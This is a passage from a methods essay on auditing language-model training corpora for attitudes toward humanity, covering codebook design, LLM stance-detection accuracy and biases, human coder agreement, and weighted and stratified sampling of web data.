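One of their experiments suggests that esteem and goodwill may even move in opposite directions. The researchers lowered people's humanity-esteem with pictures such as one of a Palestinian man carrying a dying boy, whose caption blamed unrest for innocent deaths. Many people who see such a picture would presumably also want to help, though this is a guess, because Jarrett doesn't mention any measure of that wish. A report of an atrocity could plausibly worsen a reader's opinion of humanity and increase their concern for it.

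*The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality* (Kaufman, Yaden and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence, from questionnaires given to 1,518 people. Its "faith in humanity" scale includes the statement "I think people are mostly good", which is close to esteem. Its "humanism" scale is about valuing each person and includes "I tend to treat others as valuable". The two scales correlated at 0.60, but faith in humanity correlated at only 0.34 with a third scale, "Kantianism", which is about not using people merely as a means. A statistical model with three separate traits fitted the answers much better than a model with one.

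These scales are only rough stand-ins for the two labels. The humanism scale also contains "I tend to admire others", which sounds more like esteem. A better example of goodwill is an item in *Ritual's collective effervescence, awe, and social identity* about how much people care when bad things happen to anyone in the world, with no mention of whether the victims are good. All of this evidence comes from questionnaires, so it shows that the two attitudes can differ but not how often they do in a corpus.

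The codebook can record esteem as high, low, mixed or not expressed. Goodwill needs different values, which record whether the speaker wishes humans well, wishes them ill, disregards them or expresses no attitude to their welfare.

### When indifference counts

We propose counting a passage as disregard only when human welfare is at stake in it and the speaker gives that welfare no weight. Silence about humanity, as in a bread recipe, isn't evidence of disregard.

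The coder would first ask whether the passage is about something that would greatly help or harm people in general, such as a pandemic or human extinction. If it is, the coder would then check whether the speaker judges what should happen or whether it matters, and whether the effect on people plays any part in that judgement. "Whether humans survive the century is of no importance" is an explicit case. An implicit case would be an essay that ranks possible futures for the Earth by the number of animal species, recommends a future without people and never mentions that they would have to die.

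Requiring the speaker to reach a judgement keeps technical writing, including a good deal of earth science, from being labelled as indifferent to humanity. A paper on how an asteroid impact would heat the atmosphere may not mention the dead, but that doesn't make it a recommendation. Implicit disregard will still be harder to label than explicit disregard because coders have to notice something that is missing, so an auditor should count the two separately.

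The measured rate of disregard also depends on the denominator. Suppose that 10,000 passages discuss humans as a kind, human welfare is at stake in 400 of them, and 20 of those 400 show disregard. Disregard then appears in 0.2% of all the passages, which looks negligible, but in 5% of the passages where a speaker had the opportunity to care.

The labels also have to distinguish disregard from ill will, in which the speaker wants humans to come to harm. Bertrams and Krispenz's study shows how close the two can be. They gave 817 German speakers a scale for the "need for chaos", a desire to destroy the established order. One statement describes getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries, and another describes fantasising about a disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again. They found that enjoying destruction and wanting to rebuild were distinct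 but strongly related. They also note that the scale's statements don't primarily express hatred of human beings, although they involve accepting massive harm to them.

In the fantasy about starting again, the deaths are a means to something else. The simplest rule is to count any wish for mass death as ill will, whatever its purpose, and to reserve "disregard" for speakers who don't care whether people live or die.

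On the original seven statements, the need for chaos correlated at only −0.12 with faith in humanity, so the willingness to see enormous harm done may not depend much on a low opinion of people. But most respondents rejected the statements about destruction as strongly as the scale allowed, which may have kept the correlation small.

### Whose attitude it is

Authors often write down attitudes they don't share. The codebook should have one label for the voice expressing the attitude (the author, a quoted person or a character) and another for whether the author endorses the attitude, rejects it or leaves the matter open. The second label is necessary even when the author is speaking, because a satirist who writes "by all means let us boil the oceans" means the opposite.

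A coder usually can't judge endorsement from one sentence. The classifier behind MGEN processed only single sentences, although the collection keeps the full document around each one, averaging over 5,000 words. A novelist may not answer a villain's speech in chapter 2 until chapter 30. Coders who haven't read enough to know whether the author agrees with a statement should choose "unclear" rather than assume agreement.

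Labeling passages makes more sense than labeling whole documents, because the characters and narrator of a single novel can have different attitudes toward humanity. Coders should also note whether each character is human, machine or something else, since some experiments suggest that the kind of character affects what a model learns. An auditor can count all the attitudes or only the endorsed ones, depending on the purpose of the audit.

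### Eight sentences under the codebook

These invented sentences show how the labels work together.

| Sentence | Esteem | Goodwill | Voice | Author's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans are a virus." | Low | Not expressed | Author | Endorses |
| "Warming caused by human activity has bleached coral reefs around the world." | Not expressed | Not expressed | Author | No attitude to endorse |
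| "All of us have sinned, and God's mercy is open to every one of us." | Low | Wishes well | Author | Endorses |
| "Life hurts everyone who lives it, so the kindest thing we can do is have no more children." | Not expressed | Wishes well | Author | Endorses |
| "'People are cattle, and nobody mourns cattle,' said the duke, an hour before the villagers he had starved put him on trial." | Low | Disregard | Character | Rejects |
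| "Whether humans survive the century is of no importance." | Not expressed | Disregard | Author | Endorses |
| "'Humans are the bravest creatures we have met,' said the alien admiral, 'so we must destroy them first.'" | High | Wishes ill | Character | Unclear |
| "People can't drive in this town." | Outside the target | Outside the target | Author | Not applicable |

"Humans are a virus" does not count as ill will under the rule used here, which requires the speaker to want or welcome some harm. It would count if the speaker added "and the cure can't come soon enough." Another auditor could reasonably decide that the metaphor is enough by itself, because people generally want to get rid of viruses. Either rule is workable, but the codebook has to specify one, because the phrase is familiar enough that the choice could change the totals.

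The sentence about reefs reports damage and its cause without blaming anybody. A careless coder might still take it for an accusation. If the author had added that people everywhere knew about the damage and didn't care, the sentence would express low esteem.

If coders can choose only "for" or "against", one might reasonably label a sermon on original sin as hostile and another might reasonably label it as friendly. Kidd and Morgan discuss Augustine's version of the doctrine, which holds that human nature is corrupt and that only divine grace can overcome the corruption. A preacher who believes this thinks badly of people but wants them saved. In a corpus with many sermons, the coders' habits could determine whether religious writing appears to be for or against humanity.

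The argument against having children comes from antinatalism, the view that people should stop reproducing. Kidd mentions antinatalists among those who condemn humanity, but this speaker is closer to pessimism, condemning life and feeling sorry for the people who have to live it. The labels in the table are therefore correct but incomplete, because they record the same goodwill for this sentence as for an appeal for famine relief. The codebook needs one more yes-or-no entry for whether the speaker wants humanity to end. The answer would be yes for both the antinatalist and the alien admiral, though for very different reasons.

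The duke example includes a clue to the author's view, because the story puts him on trial. Many villains' speeches include no such clue, and a coder who saw only the quoted words would have no reason to think the author disagreed with them.

### What happens when the definition is wrong

Halterman and Keith used a simulation to test whether a better model or a statistical correction could make up for a vague codebook. They generated 10,000 artificial records to represent documents, some of which described protests, and gave each record a numerical outcome, such as a share of the vote. Peaceful protests raised the outcome by one point, while violent events lowered it by five. The complete codebook excluded violence. The incomplete one didn't mention it, so experts and the simulated language model both counted violent events as protests. The researchers then used 1,000 expert labels to correct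 the model's errors, and repeated the procedure 250 times.

The corrected estimates centred on the true effect when the codebook was complete, and a more accurate model made them more precise. When the codebook was incomplete, they remained wrong however accurate the model was. The correction compares the model's labels with the experts' labels and removes the difference, so if the experts are applying the same faulty definition, it can only bring the model closer to the faulty answer.

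In the simulation, peaceful protests make up about 14.4% of the documents and violent events 5%. The incomplete codebook counts both as protests, so it finds protests in 19.4% of the documents, about a third too many. A peaceful protest raises the outcome by one point and a violent event lowers it by five, so protests appear to lower the outcome by about half a point on average: (14.4 × 1 − 5 × 5) / 19.4 ≈ −0.5.

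The same thing could easily happen with attitudes toward humanity. Suppose that out of 1,000 passages about humankind, 30 express ill will toward people and another 120 express a low opinion of people but wish them well. A codebook that asks only about "hostility" might count all 150. The audit would then find that 15% of the passages are hostile, although only 3% express ill will, and neither a perfect classifier nor more expert labels would correct the error.

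Halterman and Keith propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete. It should cover every aspect that specialists consider relevant to the definition, and two experts who have only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. Agreement isn't enough, because in the simulation every expert with the incomplete codebook labels violent events the same way, so they would all agree on the wrong labels. Specialists have to catch such an omission, but there is no established group of specialists in counting attitudes toward humanity. An auditor could ask philosophers who study misanthropy and psychologists who measure humanity-esteem to look for missing distinctions. Publishing the separate labels rather than a single score would also help, because other researchers could then combine them under a different definition.

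The simulation assumes that each document has one correct label once the codebook is complete, which may be false for some writing about humanity. Two careful readers of a bitter joke about the human race can disagree about whether its author means it, and adding another rule may not settle the disagreement. In those cases the auditor should keep both labels instead of forcing the coders to agree.

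Adding rules also makes the instructions longer, and language models tend to follow long instructions less reliably. An auditor can limit this problem by first asking the model whether a passage discusses humans as a kind, much as the political audit identified the topic before the stance. Most passages would not, so the model would need the longer instructions only for the rest.

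## Detecting stance toward a target with language models

Half a million documents are too many for people to read, so a language model has to apply most of the codebook. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this task, called stance detection, for years. The model receives a text and a target, and labels the text as for the target, against it, or neither. The same text can need different labels for different targets. *tWT–WT* (Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly, 2021) gives the example of a tweet reporting that analysts still expected the health insurers Aetna and Humana to merge but thought a merger of Anthem and Cigna unlikely. The tweet counts as supporting the Aetna deal and refuting the Anthem one.

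### From a 2016 contest to prompted models

Stance detection took its usual form in 2016, when SemEval, a series of language-processing contests, included one on stance in tweets. Nineteen teams trained systems on labeled tweets about targets such as atheism and Hillary Clinton. Mohammad and colleagues, who ran the contest, beat all of them with a simple program that counted short sequences of words and letters. It scored 69 on the contest's 100-point scale. It scored 74.5 on tweets that gave an opinion of the target, but only 43.2 on tweets that gave an opinion of something else. A reader has to infer the stance in such tweets, for instance from praise for a rival candidate. Much writing about humanity probably also leaves its stance to be inferred, as when an essay praises a valley for having no people in it.

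Early systems mostly used a separate model for each target, which *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes as the basic practice. An audit would have needed hundreds of labeled passages about humanity before training could start. Large language models removed that requirement because they can work from a written description of the target and the labels.

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, compared five prompted models on 3,006 English texts (the VAST dataset) and 2,584 Chinese conversations. One, Jev, is a specialised model that picks an answer from a fixed list. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on labelled examples from each dataset.

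| Model | Accuracy, English texts | Accuracy, Chinese conversations | Cost of the English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% | $3.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% | $4.71 |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% | $0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% | $0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the task | 79.3% | 61.0% | not reported |

The cheap models nearly match the expensive ones on single English texts but fall far behind on conversations. In the conversations, Jev confused "for" with "against" 373 times, and GPT-5.6 did so 35 times. That is the worst error an audit could make, and a web corpus contains many forum threads in which "exactly" or "oh, sure" makes sense only as a reply. However, the conversations were also in another language, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the replies.

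Current models can probably score higher than this, because the researchers switched off extended reasoning and sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts in one request. Surprisingly, a small, older model got the best English score. It may have learned that dataset's labeling conventions in training, in which case some of the other models' "errors" reflect different conventions.

The scores also don't transfer directly to the codebook, because "neither" in these datasets includes texts that aren't about the target, as "neutral" does in the political audit.

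An auditor also has to decide how to word the target. *Stance Detection* defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, which suggests replacing the bare noun "humans" with two claims, such as "human beings are mostly good" for esteem and "it would be good if humanity flourished" for goodwill. Claims are more precise, but models seem to be less accurate with them. On the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 scored 78.0 with noun-phrase targets and 70.7 with claims. Both wordings are worth trying on the same labeled passages.

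### Whether models use the target

A high score doesn't show that a model is detecting stance toward the target. Kaushal and colleagues trained two copies of BERT, an early language model, on tweets about three mergers of health companies and tested them on a fourth. One copy was given each tweet together with the merger in question, and the other was given only the tweet. Both averaged an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect, and human experts reached about 0.74.

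The copy that wasn't given the target could do this because the wording usually indicated the label. Tweets containing "approves" tended to support a merger, tweets containing "blocks" tended to refute one, and only 2% of the tweets had different labels for different targets. The researchers then rebuilt the dataset so that wording was no longer enough. They paired tweets with mergers that the tweets didn't discuss, and added reversed targets, which turn support into refutation. On the new dataset, BERT scored 0.51 with the target and 0.26 without it, hardly better than random guessing at 0.22.

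Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, trained a model to classify the stance of Twitter replies to rumours, using each reply together with the tweet that started the rumour. They then deleted that tweet or replaced it with one about a different rumour. Some replies, such as the denial "This is false", deserve the same label whatever they answer. But even among denials that human readers couldn't interpret without the rumour, 70% of the model's predictions stayed the same after the deletion and 83% after the replacement. Predictions of support changed more often, with 40% to 58% staying the same.

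Prompted language models probably do better, though the evidence is thin. A chatbot built on the first LLaMA model scored 0.26 on Li and Scarton's measure when given only the reply, and 0.42 when also given the rumour. *Stanceformer* (Garg and Caragea, 2024) added extra weight to the target's words inside several BERT-type models, but this raised their average scores by only 0.3 to 1.8 points out of 100. None of these studies tested a current model, so an auditor has to repeat the test on one.

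A labeller that responds to bitterness but ignores its target would badly distort an audit of attitudes toward humanity. People complain about landlords, referees and software updates far more often than about the human race, and the labeller would count those complaints as misanthropy.

### Tone, irony and unfamiliar targets

Even a model that uses the target may rely on tone as a shortcut. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) found negative language in more than half of the supportive posts in two datasets. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, showed that language models tend to classify positive texts as support and negative texts as opposition. They grouped texts by tone and measured, within each group, how much a model's success at identifying texts varied between those for the target, those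 against it and those that were neither. A score of 0 would mean that it identified all three equally well.

GPT-3.5 scored 27.1 on the SemEval tweets, where lower is better. A prompt warning that tone is a misleading cue improved this only to 23.8, and the same warning made Llama 2 slightly worse. Adding worked examples improved GPT-3.5's score to 18.1 but worsened Llama 2's from 17.8 to 27.5. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may no longer mistake tone for stance, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a sentence in the prompt will fix the problem. If it persists, the audit will count grief-filled writing about famines and massacres as hostile to the victims.

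Irony causes a different error. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, rated how indirectly each text expresses its stance, from 0 to 1, using seven features that include sarcasm, an unnamed target and a tone at odds with the stance. GPT-4o mini correctly labeled 86% of SemEval tweets rated between 0.1 and 0.2, but 38% of those rated between 0.7 and 0.8. On direct tweets, its typical mistake was to label a tweet as opposing the target when it didn't. As the tweets became more indirect, it answered "none" more often, reaching 75% of those rated above 0.8.

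Niu and Zhang tried fifteen remedies on the 187 hardest tweets, including step-by-step reasoning, Wikipedia lookups and debates between several copies of the model. Most reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Models pushed to infer more reported more stances that weren't there, while cautious ones missed more. A language model rated indirectness, and two other models largely agreed with its ratings, but no person checked them. The four models tested are also older than the five prompted models in the table. Still, if the pattern holds for writing about humanity, an audit would detect blunt misanthropy but label witty misanthropy "not expressed".

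Accuracy also varies with the target. Kaushal and colleagues' model scored 0.72 on a new merger between health companies but only 0.43 on one between entertainment companies. Prompted models vary too, even though nobody trains them on particular targets. In Garg and Caragea's tests, GPT-3.5 scored 73.3 on Hillary Clinton and 24.9 on atheism. A good average over many targets is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on "humans as a kind", which is an unusually abstract target.

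### Scoring several attitudes separately

A passage such as a sermon on sin can both condemn and pity people, and a single label would miss one of those attitudes. *Towards a Multi-Entity Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis for Characterizing Directed Social Regard* (Zheng, Friedman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more detailed scheme called Directed Social Regard. Software first finds the characters in a text (people, groups and ideologies) and any events that may cause harm. It then rates the author's attitude to each one separately, from 0 to 5. The nine ratings are advocacy, opposition, dehumanisation, empathy, violence, condemnation, justification, responsibility for harm and harm suffered. Violence applies only to events, and several others apply only to characters.

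If an auditor added humanity to the list of characters, the sermon could score high on both condemnation and empathy. But the scheme has no rating for admiration, so it couldn't record that an alien admiral thinks humans are brave while planning to destroy them. Indifference is a bigger gap, because a writer who says that human survival doesn't matter might get zero on every rating, as would a cookbook that mentions people only as dinner guests.

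An audit has to measure warmth as reliably as hostility, but three people who rated about 24,000 characters and events in 2,907 short posts agreed much less about warmth. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for violence and 0.67 for opposition, compared with 0.37 for advocacy and −0.07 for empathy, which is worse than chance. One rater saw empathy in 12.6% of cases and another in 1.0%. The posts came from collections of abuse and extremism, where empathy is scarce, so ordinary text might produce better agreement.

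The trained model's ratings were off by about one point on average. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because most characters and events score 0 on most attitudes, so a model that always answered 0 would also have small errors. The paper also reports R² values of 0.11 to 0.28. R² normally measures the share of variation in the human ratings that the model explains, but these values may be rescaled errors, because each equals the corresponding error divided by five, apart from rounding. An auditor would do better to use the paper's rating scheme with a current language model than to use the trained model.

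### A pipeline in three stages

Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) offer a useful precedent in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, where they labeled 2.86 million social media posts for six kinds of hostile rhetoric about social groups, such as scapegoating and dehumanisation. Because such rhetoric was rare, they had GPT-5 pick out likely cases, which two trained people then labeled without seeing GPT-5's answers. This produced 600 test items, 262 of them positive. They tested five smaller models on these items and used the best, Qwen3-14B, to label the full collection.

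An audit of attitudes toward humanity could begin with a filter that uses little compute and only selects passages that might be about humans as a kind. It should err on the side of keeping passages, since later stages can remove false positives but can't recover discarded passages. However, a filter can achieve high recall by keeping almost everything. Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model that Gerard and colleagues tested, found 98% of the positive items, but its precision of 0.44 implies that it flagged about 97% of all the items. The auditor should therefore report the share of passages discarded alongside the recall.

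The passages the filter misses will mostly be ones that never name their target, such as a bitter passage in which "we" means everyone, or an essay on the Earth's future that doesn't mention people. The auditor can estimate the loss by having people read a sample of the discarded passages.

A mid-size model then applies the full codebook to what remains. In Gerard and colleagues' test, Qwen3-14B found 93% of the positive items, but its precision of 0.70 means that it also flagged roughly 31% of the negative items. Given how the researchers chose the negative items, many were presumably near misses, so ordinary web pages should be easier to classify.

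A model may apply its own definition of hostility instead of the codebook's. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to find toxic posts, at first giving them only the name of the category. Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors. The researchers also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the answer resembled the official definition. Models whose answers were closer tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets. Before choosing a model, an auditor could ask each candidate what makes a text hostile to humanity and reject any that count every mention of human failings as hostile.

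*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* recommends starting with a small, open model and testing the whole pipeline on the task at hand instead of trusting published benchmarks. Open models also suit an audit because other researchers can download the same version and repeat the count years later. At the prices in the table, GPT-5.6 could label 500,000 short texts for about $650, although whole web documents would cost several times more.

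Disputed cases go to a second model or a person. Disagreement between two different models is a better way to find these cases than the first model's stated confidence. Casanova and colleagues found that giving models the wrong definition changed their labels without lowering their stated confidence. Comparing models still misses any case in which both make the same mistake, so people should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

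The auditor should keep passages whose stance people can't settle. Gerard and colleagues excluded such cases, which is reasonable for a test set but tends to make the remaining items easier. In writing about humanity, the excluded passages would include many of the jokes. The auditor should also count refusals. A content filter blocked one of the English texts sent to Qwen3.8-Flash in the stance comparison, and in an audit the blocked passages would probably be among the most hostile.

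### Swapping the target

An auditor can adapt the tests from Kaushal and from Li and Scarton to humanity by using invented pairs of passages that differ in one respect. The auditor asks about humans as a kind for both passages and checks whether the label changes when it should, and only then.

| Original | Altered | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| "Humans ruin every island they reach." | "Rats ruin every island they reach." | Low esteem becomes outside the target |
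| "Humans can't be trusted with power." | "Bankers can't be trusted with power." | Low esteem becomes outside the target |
| "Humans are cruel by nature." | "Our species is cruel by nature." | Low esteem in both |
| "Mankind deserves to die out, and I weep to say it." | "Mankind deserves to die out, and I can't wait." | Wishes ill in both |

A labeller that ignores the target fails the pairs about rats and bankers. One that only reacts to the word "humans" fails the "our species" pair, and one that follows tone fails the last pair. Sentences that compare two targets are also useful. "Dogs are better company than people will ever be" should be labelled high esteem when the question is about dogs and low esteem when it is about humans.

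A passage's style can also bias its stance label. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* that models wrongly linked simple language with support for marijuana and African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump. If a labeller similarly mistakes plain or nonstandard English for hostility to humanity, the audit will exaggerate how hostile forum posts are compared with newspapers. The audit should therefore rewrite some passages in another style and check that their labels stay the same.

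### Labellers trained to be polite

Developers train assistants to speak considerately about people. A model with that training might also understate hostility in the text it classifies, and label "the planet would be better off without us" as a neutral remark about ecology. An audit that relied on those labels would then undercount text hostile to humanity.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested how three small post-trained models label tweets. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others, which fits the worry that such models understate hostility. Mistral-Instruct, however, wrongly flagged 60% of the tweets that were not hate speech. All three models understated opposition to legalising abortion. Opponents wrote 67.5% of the tweets, but the models labeled only 28%, 44% and 44% as opposed, and much of the difference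 went to "none". Prompts that stressed safety, or told the model to act only as a labeling function, did not reliably help.

Post-training may well cause some of these errors. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, according to *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), so it and Mistral-Instruct have a common origin, yet they err in opposite directions on offensive and hateful language. But Kotte tested no base models, so we can't tell which errors existed before post-training. None of the tweets concerned humanity either. There is therefore evidence that post-trained models mislabel socially sensitive text, but no direct evidence that they understate hostility toward humans as a kind. They could just as easily overstate it, for example by labelling a report on coral reefs as misanthropic.

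One test would compare a base model with its post-trained version on passages that people have labeled. Both prompts should include the same worked examples, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions alone. The post-trained version will probably make fewer mistakes overall, so the comparison needs a control, such as matching passages and questions about wolves. Suppose post-training cuts the share of missed hostile passages from 25% to 10% for wolves, but only from 25% to 22% for humans. That would suggest a specific bias against labeling passages as hostile toward people. People would have to label both versions of each passage, since "wolves should be wiped out" is more likely to be sincere than the same sentence about humans.

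Comparing labellers from different developers is easier but less informative. Disagreement means at least one is wrong and shows the auditor which labels to check, but labellers that agree may share a bias. A majority vote among Kotte's three models would still have underestimated opposition to abortion, because all three were biased in the same direction.

### Agreement between human coders

All these tests depend on human labels, and human coders disagree. The percentage of passages on which they agree is a poor measure of how well they agree about a rare label. Suppose two coders read 1,000 passages and each marks 20 as wishing humanity ill, but only 10 of those are the same passages. They agree on 98% of the passages, but coders who each marked 20 at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement: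 (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49. The auditor should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their differences and report it separately for each label, because an average can hide a failure like the one on empathy.

Some disagreements are plain mistakes, which even stance researchers can make. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the message "I am happy that Trump won this presidential race" as favourable to Hillary Clinton, presumably by mistake. Other disagreements come from a gap in the codebook or too little context, and the auditor can fix those.

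What remains may reflect the coders' own views. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. For the posts that disparaged Black people, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs saw less racism (correlation −0.57), and those who scored higher on altruism saw more (correlation 0.44). The researchers deliberately asked for people's own perceptions without giving them a definition, so a strict codebook should weaken such effects, though it may not remove them. A coder who thinks people are awful could easily read "humans are selfish" as a statement of fact that expresses no attitude.

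The auditor could easily test whether this happens by asking each coder Luke and Maio's single question about how favourable they are toward human beings in general, then checking whether the answers predict the labels. Coders could also relabel some passages a month later. A coder who changes a label was probably guessing, but if two coders disagree about a passage and both repeat their original labels, they interpret it differently.

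Where these differences are real, the auditor should publish each coder's label alongside any final verdict. Sap and colleagues similarly recommend reporting who gave the ratings and looking beyond a single averaged decision. If coders with a high opinion of humanity find ill will in 3% of passages and coders with a low opinion find it in 2%, readers learn more from the two figures than from an average of 2.5%. The auditor should then compare a model's labels with each group's, because a model can agree well with the average while consistently matching one group more closely than the other.

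## Sampling a corpus and estimating the share of each stance

An auditor with a codebook and a tested labeler still has to decide which text to count. They then have to estimate each stance's share, which may be tiny, from a few thousand documents that experts have read and far more that only a model has labeled.

### Which text to count

Developers throw away most of the text they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model of that name, describes how they started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, adult sites, non-English text and other problems left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The final training mixture, Dolma 3 Mix, has 3.15 billion web documents, along with academic papers, code and encyclopedia articles.

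An auditor could sample the raw crawl, the filtered corpus or the final training mixture. The raw crawl is closest to what people publish online. The mixture matters most for the inheritance argument, because the model is trained only on that. Auditing both the raw crawl and the mixture would show whether the developers' choices made the text more favorable to people.

Quality filters could easily have removed misanthropic text without anyone intending it. The Olmo 3 developers scored web pages for quality with a classifier whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of questions with simple explanations. A rant about the human race probably resembles those examples less than a patient account of how vaccines work does, so the classifier would probably score it lower.

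### Documents, tokens and training passes

Even within one mixture, the hostile share depends on how the documents are weighted. Let z be 1 for a hostile document and 0 for any other, and let w be the document's weight. The share is the sum of w × z over all documents, divided by the sum of w. Setting w to 1 gives the share of documents, and setting it to the document's length in tokens gives the share of tokens in the corpus. Multiplying that length by the number of times the document is used in training gives the share of tokens used in training.

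These figures, calculated from the counts in *Olmo 3*, show how much the choice matters:

| Source in Dolma 3 Mix | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Tokens in the mixture per token available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Code | 13.6% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.5% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Academic PDFs | 2.2% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
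| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Academic PDFs are long, so their share of tokens is six times their share of documents. A number above 1 in the last column means the developers repeated text from that source, and a number below 1 means they left some out.

When measuring stances by token count, the auditor should weight a bitter speech about mankind in a novel by the length of the speech, not the length of the novel. Otherwise, a 200-word speech could cause all 100,000 words of a novel to be counted as hostile.

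Repetition can also change the result within a source. One example in the Olmo 3 report discards the bottom 40% of web pages by quality and repeats the top 5% seven times. Suppose that 0.3% of the bottom 40%, 0.2% of the middle 55% and 0.05% of the top 5% are hostile, and that the model reads the middle group once. Hostile pages then make up 0.23% of the available pages but only 0.14% of the pages the model reads, counting repeats.

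The image-sharing site Pinterest has a similar problem when it measures unwanted content. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) count views instead of images, so a picture that a million people see counts a million times. In a corpus audit, the equivalent of a view is one training pass over a document.

To calculate this share, an auditor needs to know how often the developers repeated each source, and many don't disclose this. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is a good example to follow because it lists the raw token count, number of repetitions and "effective" token count for every dataset used to train the model Soofi S. Without these figures, the auditor can report shares by document and by token but can't determine how much of each stance the model was trained on.

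### Duplicates and large websites

If a post calling for human extinction is copied to 2,000 websites, it counts 2,000 times in the raw crawl and once after deduplication. How many times it counts in training depends on how the developers repeat or weight documents. The Olmo 3 developers discarded the number of copies and repeated pages by quality, up to seven times. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the developers of another open model treated many copies as a sign of quality. They gave documents with two to five copies a weight of 3 and those with more than 1,000 a weight of 10, so the post would count ten times.

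A uniform sample of documents gives a valid estimate for the corpus it came from, even if many of the documents are copies or come from one large website. But if all the hostile documents in the sample come from one forum, they are weak evidence about the next crawl, which may not include that forum.

Sampling several pages from the same site reduces precision further, because those pages tend to be alike. The loss depends on the number of pages per site, m, and on how similar they are, ρ, which runs from 0 (no more alike than any two pages) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the effective sample size, the number of independently chosen pages that would be equally informative.

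Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, measured how much pages from the same site resemble each other, using about three million pages from 532,628 websites. Ten classifiers scored the pages for quality or topic, and differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in their scores. If stance toward humanity were equally clustered, with an intraclass correlation (ρ) of about 0.5, then 2,000 pages taken five to a site would give about the same precision as 667 independent pages.

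Stance may well be less clustered than quality, since people with friendly and hostile views of humanity can argue on the same forum. An auditor can estimate ρ from the model's labels before paying for expert ones. It is safer to take one passage per document and spread the sample over many sites. The auditor should also recalculate the result without the largest contributors, because a share that halves when one forum is removed mostly reflects that forum.

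### Uniform, keyword and stratified samples

The political audit drew a uniform sample by reservoir sampling. For a sample of 2,000, a program keeps the first 2,000 documents, then keeps the 2,001st with probability 2,000/2,001, the 2,002nd with probability 2,000/2,002, and so on. Each time it keeps a new document, it discards a random one from the sample to make room.

Pinterest uses a weighted version, in which the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each item, raises it to the power 1/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the highest results. An auditor could set w to a document's token count times the number of passes training makes over it. As long as the sample is a small part of the corpus, the fraction of sampled documents that are hostile then directly estimates the hostile share of the text used in training, counting repeats.

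Uniform samples are easy to analyse but inefficient for measuring rare attitudes. Suppose 0.2% of the documents in a corpus are hostile to humanity as a whole. Experts would find about four in a random sample of 2,000. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.002 × 0.998 / 2,000), or 0.10 percentage points. An audit that found exactly four could only narrow the share to between roughly 0.05% and 0.5%.

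A keyword search would find far more hostile documents per hour of reading, but the auditor would learn nothing about the documents the search missed, no matter how many matches the experts labeled.

A stratified sample keeps most of the efficiency of a search without this flaw. The auditor divides the corpus into groups, or strata, samples each one at its own rate and weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose that a cheap filter picks out a likely 5% of the corpus, of which 3.8% is hostile, and that only 0.01% of the remaining 95% is hostile. The overall share is still 0.2%:

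0.05 × 3.8% + 0.95 × 0.01% ≈ 0.2%

Now the auditor divides the 2,000 expert labels equally between the two groups. Each group contributes a variance (the square of a standard error) equal to its squared share of the corpus times p(1 − p)/n, where p is the hostile share of the group and n the number of labels:

- likely 5%: 0.05² × 0.038 × 0.962 / 1,000 ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁸
- remaining 95%: 0.95² × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 1,000 ≈ 9.0 × 10⁻⁸

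The square root of the sum is about 0.043 percentage points, less than half the standard error of the uniform sample. A uniform sample would need about 11,000 labels to be this precise.

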